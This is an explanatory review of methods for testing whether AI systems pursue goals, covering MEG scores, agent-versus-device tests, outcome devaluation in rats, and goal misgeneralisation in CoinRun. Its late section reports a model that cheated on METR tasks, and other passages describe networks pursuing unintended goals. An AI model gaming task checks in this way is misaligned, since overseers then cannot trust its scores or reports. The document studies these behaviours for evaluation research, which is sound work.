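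Even with well-chosen variables, a test can't always separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. Testers can therefore find evidence of a plan for next week in the system's effects on tomorrow. But a high score for an outcome doesn't show that the system would still pursue that outcome if it no longer led to anything else.

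Researchers tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and earns a reward for reaching the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row, and the wind sometimes blows the system a square towards it. In one experiment, they made the best policy increasingly erratic, raising its rate of deviations from 10 to 90 per cent. The score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to nearly zero, and the score for the best-fitting goal the algorithm could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

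The starting figure of 2.4 is surprisingly low, since the best policy without deviations scored 37.8. This is probably because the models make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas a policy that errs at random is as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a system that usually heads for its goal can still score close to zero because its mistakes don't follow the same pattern as the models' mistakes. This is a form of the capability confound, which later work tries to address with scores that control for ability.

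In the second experiment, they widened the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward fell as the goal widened, apart from a small rise at the end, because a wider goal is easier to reach by luck, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming. The other score stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the actual reward did. In the first row, the search did worse than the actual reward, so it can miss a better goal. MacDermott and colleagues say the search gives only a lower bound.

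The score also depends on where the system goes. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of a grid and get very different scores.

### Agents and devices

Chance is an easy opponent to beat. A mouse that follows a wall is far from random, but a simple rule may explain its path better than a goal does. Orseau and colleagues compare goals with rules of this kind. They call a system a "device" when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" when they describe it by the function it optimises. Anything physical can be described either way, so they ask which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable. If both start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives:

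P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. Ideally, each average would cover every rule or goal that a computer program can express, with more weight on the shorter ones. But a general planner, which converts any goal into actions, is itself a fairly short program, so a device description never has to be much longer than the matching agent description. To address this problem, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

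The tests used much smaller families of descriptions. A triangle moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In each device description, the triangle's next move depended on its previous move and the kind of square in front of it. In each agent description, the triangle headed for one of the balloons and made occasional mistakes. The figures below are negative logarithms of the probability of each path, so lower figures mean better predictions.

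| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results mostly match intuition. The triangle counted as an agent even when it took almost twice as long as necessary, because it was unlikely to reach that balloon by accident. The path that changed direction halfway counted as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without goal switching, the agent figure was 92.1 and the path would have counted as a device's.

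Two of the results are less informative than they look. The wall-following triangle might be described as wanting to avoid walls, but the method did not test that description because the only goals it compared were the four balloons. For the random moves, the method gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device, but a model that gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either description. The method can only compare agent with device, even when neither explains the moves, whereas MEG would be close to zero in that case.

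The always-north robot is a problem here too. Suppose it crosses open floor to a balloon ten squares due north, and the other balloons lie in other directions. The formulas that Orseau and colleagues used give a probability of about 87 per cent that the robot is an agent, and a longer path would raise it further. The device explanation does badly because its probability is spread over a huge number of possible rules, while there are only four goals. Giving substantial weight to rules such as "always move north" would bring the probabilities of the agent and device explanations much closer. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such choices and call the probability subjective, since it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

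### Comparing ways to produce a policy

Both methods are hard to apply to large networks, because they require the tester to work out the best actions for many possible goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid this. They ask whether a policy looks more like the product of a reward or the product of chance, without identifying the reward. One way to produce a policy is to choose every action at random. Another is to choose a reward function at random and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. Their score is the ratio of the probabilities that these two procedures would produce the policy in question:

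G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions)

A policy that is nearly optimal for many reward functions gets a high score. Xu and Rivera also use a third procedure, in which only a few situations give any reward. They expect these sparse rewards to favour policies that look many steps ahead.

Nobody can list every reward function, so a classifier is used to estimate the ratio. It is trained to tell apart policies produced by two of the procedures, with equal numbers from each. If it gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, the policy's score is p/(1 − p), so a p of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

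The first experiment used 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions, in which the system could always stay where it was. The best clue to a policy's origin was whether it got stuck in one state. Policies derived from rewards got stuck less often and passed through states with more ways out, which fits earlier theoretical work on why optimal policies tend to preserve options. But the classifiers couldn't reliably tell sparse rewards from ordinary ones in these worlds. In worlds with less structure, the best policies for different rewards varied so much that they were hard to distinguish from random policies.

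The next test used a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on ordinary random rewards, and their classifiers separated the two groups well. To see what the classifiers had learned, they took policies trained on the real taxi task and altered 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings hardly changed, which Xu and Rivera took as strong evidence that the classifiers weren't tracking this kind of long-term coherence, and were probably responding to how often a policy stayed put. They describe their tests of generalisation in this environment as inconclusive.

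Finally, Xu and Rivera further trained copies of a language model, Meta's Llama-2-7B, on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others from only one or ten random tokens in each passage. They then used a classifier on the networks' activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it processes text. On copies trained on a different set of problems, the classifier ranked the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, then the ten-token copies, then the rest.

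This shows that the training method left a trace in the network's activity and that the trace carried over to similar material, but it is weak evidence about goals. A model that learns from one random token per passage is still learning to predict text, and has no obvious need to plan further ahead than a model that learns from all of them. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they can't independently confirm what their classifiers measure. They also say that the language-model classifier may respond to quirks of the training procedure, and they didn't test it on other kinds of model.

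### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

All these scores depend on the tester's choices. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

In one, there is no cheese. Every strategy is then as good as any other, so a tester can't tell a mouse that wanders at random from one that is looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition makes any system goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence. They acknowledge that MEG is zero in this case, but object that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours come out as equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence, since a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way. The example does show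 that a zero can be a false negative, as with the cat at the empty mousehole. To find out whether the mouse is after cheese, the tester has to put some in the grid in some trials.

In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the score then depends on how one formalises "affecting" the outcome. But the score seems to be zero under MEG's definition, because if every policy leads to the black hole, they all have the same expected utility and the coin toss is the only model. The tester could get a different result by recording something the mouse does control, such as how long it takes to fall in, but that would test a different goal.

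Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. One can always add another condition to the description, and they see no general way to decide where to stop.

Testers can separate some of these descriptions by creating conditions in which they predict different behaviour, for example by offering the mouse bread or feeding it beforehand. But they can't test every condition, and descriptions that agree in all the tested conditions will predict equally well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that behaviour can in principle identify a system's goal if the system optimises and generalises perfectly, and the tester can observe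 everything and design new environments at will. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

The CliffWorld results also support Rajcic and Søgaard. When the goal had four squares, a narrower goal predicted the policy much better than the reward that had produced it. The highest-scoring goal is therefore the best predictor in that grid, but not necessarily the system's one true goal. Allowing a wider class of utility functions can also never lower the maximum score, so testers can't say how goal-directed a system is until they have fixed the class.

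In the example with two mice, both smell the cheese, see what the other decides and choose where to go, all at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, which creates a loop that the causal diagrams behind MEG don't allow. If the mice are rivals, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that methods from game theory can handle such cases only with computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

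The tester can avoid this loop. Two mice that move at the same moment can't see each other's choice beforehand, and if they react to each other's previous moves, the tester can put the decisions in time order. In either case, the tester can treat one mouse as part of the other's environment and hold its policy fixed. A bluff that helps the first mouse later would count in its favour, since MEG considers the whole sequence of decisions. But the resulting score applies only to that partner. If the second mouse learns to see through the bluff, the environment has changed and the tester has to start again. This is a serious practical limit for testing AI agents that deal with people and other agents.

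Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to recognise each network's task from its weights, the settings that training adjusts. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a classifier that reads raw weights may fail even if the information is there. Networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so the weight in a given position may play a different part in each network. Xu and Rivera's language-model classifier read activations instead and did find a difference, although probably not one in goals.

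*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) supports the general claim about objectivity by arguing that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. One example is the choice between testing a model alone and testing it with its harness.

But a measurement can depend on a frame of reference and still be useful. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but everyone who measures it relative to the road will get the same figure. Similarly, once a tester has stated the variables, the class of goals and the environment, anyone who does the calculation will get the same score, which is 0.19 for the 80 per cent mouse. The score can also show that a favoured hypothesis predicts no better than chance. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but MacDermott and colleagues give no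 rule for converting a score from one set of variables to another, so two scores are comparable only if the testers made the same choices.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this. They don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided and are open to using them as practical tools if testers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would rather place AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observe features such as persistence, without first defining a goal. That would help in the case of the two mice, because the tester could watch the interaction without having to solve it mathematically. But the tester would still have to choose a description, because reporting that a system persisted requires saying what it persisted in doing.

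## Can a change of conditions tell a goal from a habit, or one goal from another?

A fixed routine can look exactly like the pursuit of a goal until conditions change. MacDermott and colleagues proposed a score for goal-directedness called MEG. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right gets the same score as one that follows the cheese, but the first mouse scores 0 if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side.

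The same method gives the scores in between. If the cheese is on the right in a fraction q of the runs, the mouse that always goes right scores ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln (1 − q).

| Runs with cheese on the right | Mouse that always goes right | Mouse that goes to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

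Even when the cheese is on the left in one run in ten, the blind routine scores 0.37, almost twice the 0.19 of a clumsy mouse that approaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time wherever it is. A tester who looked only at the average would rank the two in the wrong order. The correct order is clear from the runs with the cheese on the left, where the routine never finds it and the clumsy mouse still finds it 80 per cent of the time.

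MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes a system only in the conditions tested. They suggest that a true goal would still predict behaviour when conditions change, whereas a spurious one would predict it only in some conditions, perhaps because it correlates with the true goal there. They leave this extension to future work. Animal psychologists have used such changes since the early 1980s.

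### Making the reward worthless

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing the lever brings it. Or past rewards may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, which psychologists call a habit. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the rat wants the food. Outcome devaluation makes a reward worthless and tests whether the behaviour that used to earn it stops without further training.

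Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then paired one food with an injection that made the rats ill, so that they came to avoid it. This was the earned food for some rats and the free food for others. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had come to avoid the earned food pressed less than the others. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference.

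The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had, even a rat acting from habit would have gradually pressed less, through trial and error, as it received food it now disliked. Without food, the rat can rely only on what it learned earlier, which is that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad. Pressing always declines when the lever stops delivering food, so a decline alone isn't evidence that the rat is acting on a goal, and the experimenters have to compare the rats with a control group. They also have to check that the rats refuse the food, since a rat that never acquired the aversion would still have reason to press.

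Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. The same action can therefore begin as the pursuit of a goal and become a habit, even though the pressing itself looks the same.

Contingency degradation keeps the value of the food the same but removes the advantage of acting. Suppose that each second, a press brings a pellet with probability 0.1, and no pellet comes without a press. The experimenter then adds free pellets, also with probability 0.1, in the seconds without a press. Food follows pressing as often as before, but the rat would now get just as much by doing nothing. A rat that presses to get food should press less. To check that the rat isn't pressing less just because the free food fills it up or distracts it, experimenters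 can train two actions that earn different foods and give away only one of them. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson concluded in 1998 that rats are sensitive to unearned rewards, and their early studies of brain damage linked this learning to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the rat's brain.

The results are less secure in humans. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failures to produce habits through long training, two of which were attempts to repeat the 2009 result. Four laboratories tried again in a joint study led by Eva Pool (2022) and found no overall effect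 of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed people were, which would need a separate test.

These failures don't weaken the positive result. If behaviour changes as soon as its outcome loses value, before any new practice, the change is hard to explain without some sensitivity to the outcome. Continued pressing is more ambiguous, particularly in people, who may press a button for a snack they don't want because pressing is easy and the experimenter seems to expect it.

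### Stored and recomputed values

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers in this field often distinguish habits from goals by how the system works out the value of an action. A habitual system stores one number for each action, based on past rewards, while a goal-directed system stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value from what that outcome is worth now.

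Suppose a lever always gives a pellet worth 10 and a chain always gives sugar water worth 5. Either kind of system will choose the lever. Then the pellet's worth falls to 0, and the system learns this away from the lever. A system that recomputes values compares 0 with 5 and pulls the chain at its first opportunity. A system with stored values still compares 10 with 5 and presses the lever.

With practice, the stored value catches up with the pellets' new value. If each press moves it a tenth of the way towards what the system has just received, it falls from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, and after seven worthless pellets to 4.8. From then on the system pulls the chain, and a tester who arrived late could not tell it from one that recomputes. If the lever gives nothing during the test, the stored value falls at that same rate both in this system and in a control system whose pellets are still worth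 10. Practice during the test therefore cannot explain any difference between the two systems.

Modellers have run devaluation on simulated learners that they built to explain the animal results. The full design, which has a control group and separate stages for training and devaluation, does not seem to be a standard test for language-model agents. The closest experiment is in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which placed an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in small grids drawn in text. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent fetched the key in every run. In another, there was no door, so the key was useless, but the agent still fetched it in 17 per cent of runs. In that version, 75 per cent of the agent's unnecessary moves were towards the key.

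Whether the agent fetched the key depended mostly, but not entirely, on whether the key was useful. The result is little evidence about habit in the psychologists' sense, because the experimenters did not first train the agent to fetch keys in these grids. Its tendency to go for the useless key probably came from its earlier training on text, where keys usually matter. The experimenters also rotated and reflected the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. This is evidence against a simple routine such as "go right", which would have failed in a rotated grid.

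A proper devaluation test would need some changes for a language-model agent. An agent with fixed weights cannot relearn stored values during the test, but it can still react to the results of its actions if it reads them, so the tester would have to withhold those results. Announcing that keys are now worthless could also spoil the test, because the agent might treat the announcement as an instruction to leave them alone. It would be better to let the agent find out from an unrelated file that the room behind the blue door is empty, and then see whether it still goes for the blue key. The control agent would read that a different room is empty.

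### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Contingency degradation changes what an action achieves and checks whether the animal responds. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a similar definition of agency, in which a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. They object that the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares agent and device descriptions of what a system actually does, could mistake such a rock for an agent.

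Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and heads left or right. It can't see the cheese, which is on the right in 90 per cent of runs. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. The tester can change the ice, the cheese or both.

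| Mouse goes where it intends | Cheese is on the right | Success if it heads right | Success if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that is after the cheese should switch to heading left if only one condition changes, but should still head right if both change. But it has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting the mouse through many runs under the new conditions and recording its choices once its behavior has settled.

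The method can also separate means from ends, which MEG cannot always do. The tester delivers cheese at the same rate wherever the mouse ends up, and then changes how slippery the ice is. A mouse that wanted to be in a certain square only to get cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. If it still adjusts, it wants to be in that square for some other reason.

Kenton and colleagues apply this to an earlier safety proposal for systems that recommend content. Such a system might push people towards extreme opinions because that makes their clicks easier to predict. The proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. But developers usually build such a model from past users' behaviour. If those users had reacted differently to what they saw, the model would predict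 different clicks, and training would produce different recommendations. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the system may therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

Whether a system is an agent under this definition can depend on whether retraining counts as adapting. If an engineer rewired a heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. If the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy does not adapt, because its settings no longer change, but the training process would have produced a different policy in another environment. They consider it an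 important insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

This is a reasonable explanation of how a policy comes to fit its goal, but retraining is poor evidence about the policy itself. A system that memorised a list of turns for one maze would pass such a test as easily as one that looked for the exit, because training in a new maze would give it a new list. To find out how a finished network will behave in use, a developer has to change the conditions without changing the network's settings. The answer may also differ between kinds of system, since a language-model agent with fixed settings can still change its plan when it reads that a command now does something else, which a thermostat can't do.

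The definition also allows habits to pass. The mouse gets as many runs as it needs to settle, so a mouse that relied entirely on stored values would switch sides too, once the stored value of the old side fell below that of the new one, as the lever's fell below the chain's after seven presses. The test in *Discovering Agents* therefore separates things that adapt from things that don't. To separate goals from habits, the tester has to look at the first choices after the system learns of the change, as Adams and Dickinson did.

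The method also depends on how the tester describes the situation. If the tester leaves out the cheese, the procedure will identify the mouse's position as its goal. The tester must also label some features, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can describe the same causal situation with or without such labels, and that the procedure finds an agent only when the labels are there. They add that it gives a yes or no answer where a degree would be more fitting, and that it is a theoretical algorithm that testers can't readily use. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. They also show that the procedure treats a person and a robot who share a goal as a single agent.

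### The coin and the end of the level

The experiments so far test whether a system responds to an outcome at all, but a system can respond capably to the wrong outcome. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels otherwise varied a great deal, so the network could not memorise a sequence of moves.

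Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged the enemies and crossed the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal other than the one intended in training. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the network gets stuck or dies. The training levels could not have revealed the problem, because running to the end and getting the coin earned the same reward there.

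Testers need a baseline here as well, because a player who runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The paper's own method, ACE, raised the figure to 65.42 per cent, a clear improvement, but the network still missed the coin in about a third of levels.

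Greater variety in training helps more than one might expect. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the network became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the network could then find coins anywhere. Variety helped less in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. Networks trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was, and networks still relied on location until the cheese was placed across quite a large area in training.

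A test can show that a network has the wrong goal without showing which goal it has. In CoinRun, the network might have learned to go to the wall or to move right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the network reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The system also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic had thus come to track the wall, while the part that acts had learned to move right, and neither tracked the coin.

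"Move right" may not count as a goal, since it has no end point. The network compensated for obstacles, which a simple routine would not do, but it did so to keep moving in one direction. Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives might explain the behaviour and that showing one plausible substitute is enough for their purposes. They also applied the method of Orseau and colleagues to simulated paths in a small grid. The method gave a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably went to the cheese's old location, and about 7 per cent to one that behaved randomly when started from a new place.

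Two other experiments show how a test can separate features that occurred together in training. Networks that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour influenced their choice more than shape did. In another maze, a network earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so every key was useful. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This comes close to devaluation, because the extra keys had lost their value, and the network behaved like Adams's rats after 500 presses.

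### Identifying a goal by choosing the environment

The permeable wall worked because somebody thought of two goals and built an environment where they would lead to different behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much a tester could learn by doing this systematically. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a system's behaviour the reward that the behaviour would maximise. In any single environment, many rewards fit equally well. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, running to the end is the best policy whether the reward is for the coin or for the wall.

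Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into a kind that experiments can remove and a kind that they can't. If two rewards recommend different behaviour in some environment, the tester can build that environment and see which behaviour the system shows. But if one reward is only a rescaled version of the other, for example with utilities of +2 and −2 for the cheese instead of +1 and −1, both recommend the same behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh regard such differences as superficial because they concern only how one writes the goal down.

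They prove that a tester who can freely choose what each action leads to can remove all of the remaining ambiguity with a small number of experiments, which grows only logarithmically. For example, suppose the tester already knows the best and worst places for the system and sets their rewards at 1 and 0. To find the reward of a third place, the tester lets the system choose between staying there for ever and taking a gamble that leads to the best place for ever with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If the system stays when p is 0.5, the third place is worth at least 0.5, and the tester next tries 0.75. Each choice halves the remaining range, so seven choices narrow it to less than 0.01.

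The tester may have only a fixed set of environments to choose from. Amin and Singh show that, in this case, always picking the most informative environment next comes close to the best possible plan. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, so that the inferred reward will carry over to new tasks.

These results rest on strong assumptions that language-model agents are unlikely to meet. The system must always choose optimally, even in environments that may be quite unlike any it knows. If a place is worth 0.6 and the system mistakenly takes the gamble at 0.5, the tester will search only between 0 and 0.5 from then on. That single error prevents the tester from finding the true value. The goal must also stay the same across environments, but an AI agent's apparent goal may depend on the situation or the wording of its instructions.

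No series of experiments can even show that a system has a goal, because a system indifferent between all outcomes could behave in any way, including as if it had one. Amin and Singh therefore do not require their method to recognise indifference. The method assumes that the system has a goal and is used to work out which one. The calculation would still work for a robot that always goes north, as long as some reward happened to fit its movements, and the tester would learn that something was wrong only if no reward fitted them all.

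### Same goal, different beliefs

Even a tester who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a system that chooses its actions using a world model, an internal structure it uses to predict their effects. They assume that the system maximises a known goal and that these predictions are correct in the environment where the tester observed it. They then ask what the tester can predict about the system's behaviour in a different environment.

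Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make patients healthy. Blood pressure also affects the disease. The tester has complete data on how patients do under each treatment, and the AI's predictions match the data perfectly. The AI will then be used for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the existing data but make different predictions for these new patients. Working through their equations gives the following chances of a healthy patient.

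| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either world model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure held fixed, under one world model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure held fixed, under the other | 80% | 40% |

An AI with one of these models will prescribe B to the new patients, and an AI with the other will prescribe A, even though they have the same goal and have behaved identically so far. Without the data, the advantage that the AI sees in treatment B could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The data restrict it to between −0.4 and 0.8, which still allows either choice.

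How much a tester can predict depends on what the tester and the system know about the change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that some part of the environment will be different, and not how, the tester can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision. Observing the system in several environments helps, because each one excludes some world models. In some cases, the tester can then show that one action would be worse than another under every remaining model. This would be useful for safety if the worse action were dangerous, because the tester would not need to know exactly what the system would do instead.

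They also consider a system that pursues a substitute for the intended goal, as the CoinRun network did. If nothing is known about how the substitute relates to the goal, past behaviour gives no information about choices in the new environment. Past behaviour gives some information, though less than before, if the medical AI uses its own measure of health and that measure agrees with the official one for at least 90 per cent of the patients the official one counts as healthy. The advantage the AI assigns to treatment B must then lie between −0.64 and 0.82.

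These results are consistent with Amin and Singh's. A tester who can give the AI some patients on the second drug will see which treatment it chooses. The limits apply to conditions that the tester can't or doesn't try, which for a widely used AI system will be most of them. These limits also make the tests in this section harder to interpret. When a mouse keeps going right after the cheese has moved, it may have a habit, it may want to be on the right, or it may want the cheese and not know that the cheese has moved. Testers can sometimes check what an animal or a network has noticed, as when experimenters offer a rat the devalued food. Without such a check, they can't tell a strange goal from a mistaken belief.

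### When cheating earns the same score

The choice between goals also affects ordinary measurements of ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, expresses ability as a time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In June 2026, METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were discarded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not regard these figures as robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

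The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets a run marked as passed. Counting it as failure measures how often the model does the task as intended, but the capability confound applies, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating avoids this choice, but the remaining tasks may be those where cheating was harder or less tempting, and they may not be typical.

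As with the coin and the wall, completing a task and passing its check usually go together. A tester could separate them by closing the loophole in some runs and leaving it open in others. If the model does the work whenever the loophole is closed, the low figure understates its ability. To learn more about what the model is aiming at, the tester could leave the loophole open but let the model find out that a pass gained through it will not count. If the model then does the task properly, it was probably using the loophole to get a pass that counted. If it keeps cheating, it may have something more like a habit, or it may not have understood what it read.

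## How can a tester know that the conditions are new to the system?

Langosco and colleagues knew that a coin in the middle of a level was new to their network because they had trained the network themselves, always with the coin at the end. Someone who tests a commercial language model rarely knows what is new to it, because the developer trained it on a large part of the internet and outsiders usually can't search the training data. If the model finds its way through an odd maze, it may have worked out a route, or its training data may have included a very similar maze.

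Whether the conditions of a test are new depends on what the system has encountered before. A locked door is new to a robot that has always found that door open, but not to one that trained with doors locked at random. Both robots may turn around and take another corridor, but the first robot's detour is better evidence of flexibility, because the second may have learned a set response to locked doors.

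### Five kinds of change

Suppose a robot has learned to reach a charger in a five-by-five grid. In training, the robot always started in the bottom left corner, the charger was always in the top right, and the walls never moved. The changes below are ordered roughly by how much of this training remains useful, from most to least.

| What changes | Example in the grid | What the robot can still use |
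|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The robot starts in the bottom right corner | The map, the controls and the charger's position |
| Layout | A wall blocks the usual route | The controls and the charger's position |
| Cause and effect | The command for "up" moves the robot down | The map, once it has worked out the controls |
| Value of an outcome | The charger is dead, but a spare one works | The map and the controls, but not its old target |
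| Task | The charger is gone, and the robot must discover that pushing two blocks together ends the run | General skills, such as trying things and remembering the results |

The fourth change is outcome devaluation. The changes are not ordered by difficulty, because a robot can discover in one move that "up" means down, while a new layout full of dead ends could take hours to work out. The order also depends on the robot's training. A robot that had practised with randomly assigned controls would already have met the third change many times.

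A useful test needs conditions in which the responses that worked in training now fail. Conditions that merely never occurred in training are easy to find. The grid has 40 places where a wall could stand between two neighbouring squares, which allows more than a trillion layouts, so a tester with the training records can quickly pick one that was never used. But if that layout differs from a training layout by one wall in an unused corner, the old route still works.

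### Skill, knowledge and practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet argued that testers can infer little about a system's intelligence from its skill at a task unless they also know its prior knowledge and experience. By building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task to almost any level without making it better at anything else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. If one robot needs a million practice mazes to cope with a new maze and another needs ten, they end up equally skilled, but the second has learned far more from each maze.

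Chollet also took the developer's knowledge into account. A situation can be new to a program but familiar to its programmer, who wrote a rule for it. If an engineer has programmed the robot to go round by the east side whenever the door is locked, the detour reflects the engineer's foresight. A stricter test therefore uses situations that neither the system nor its developer has met.

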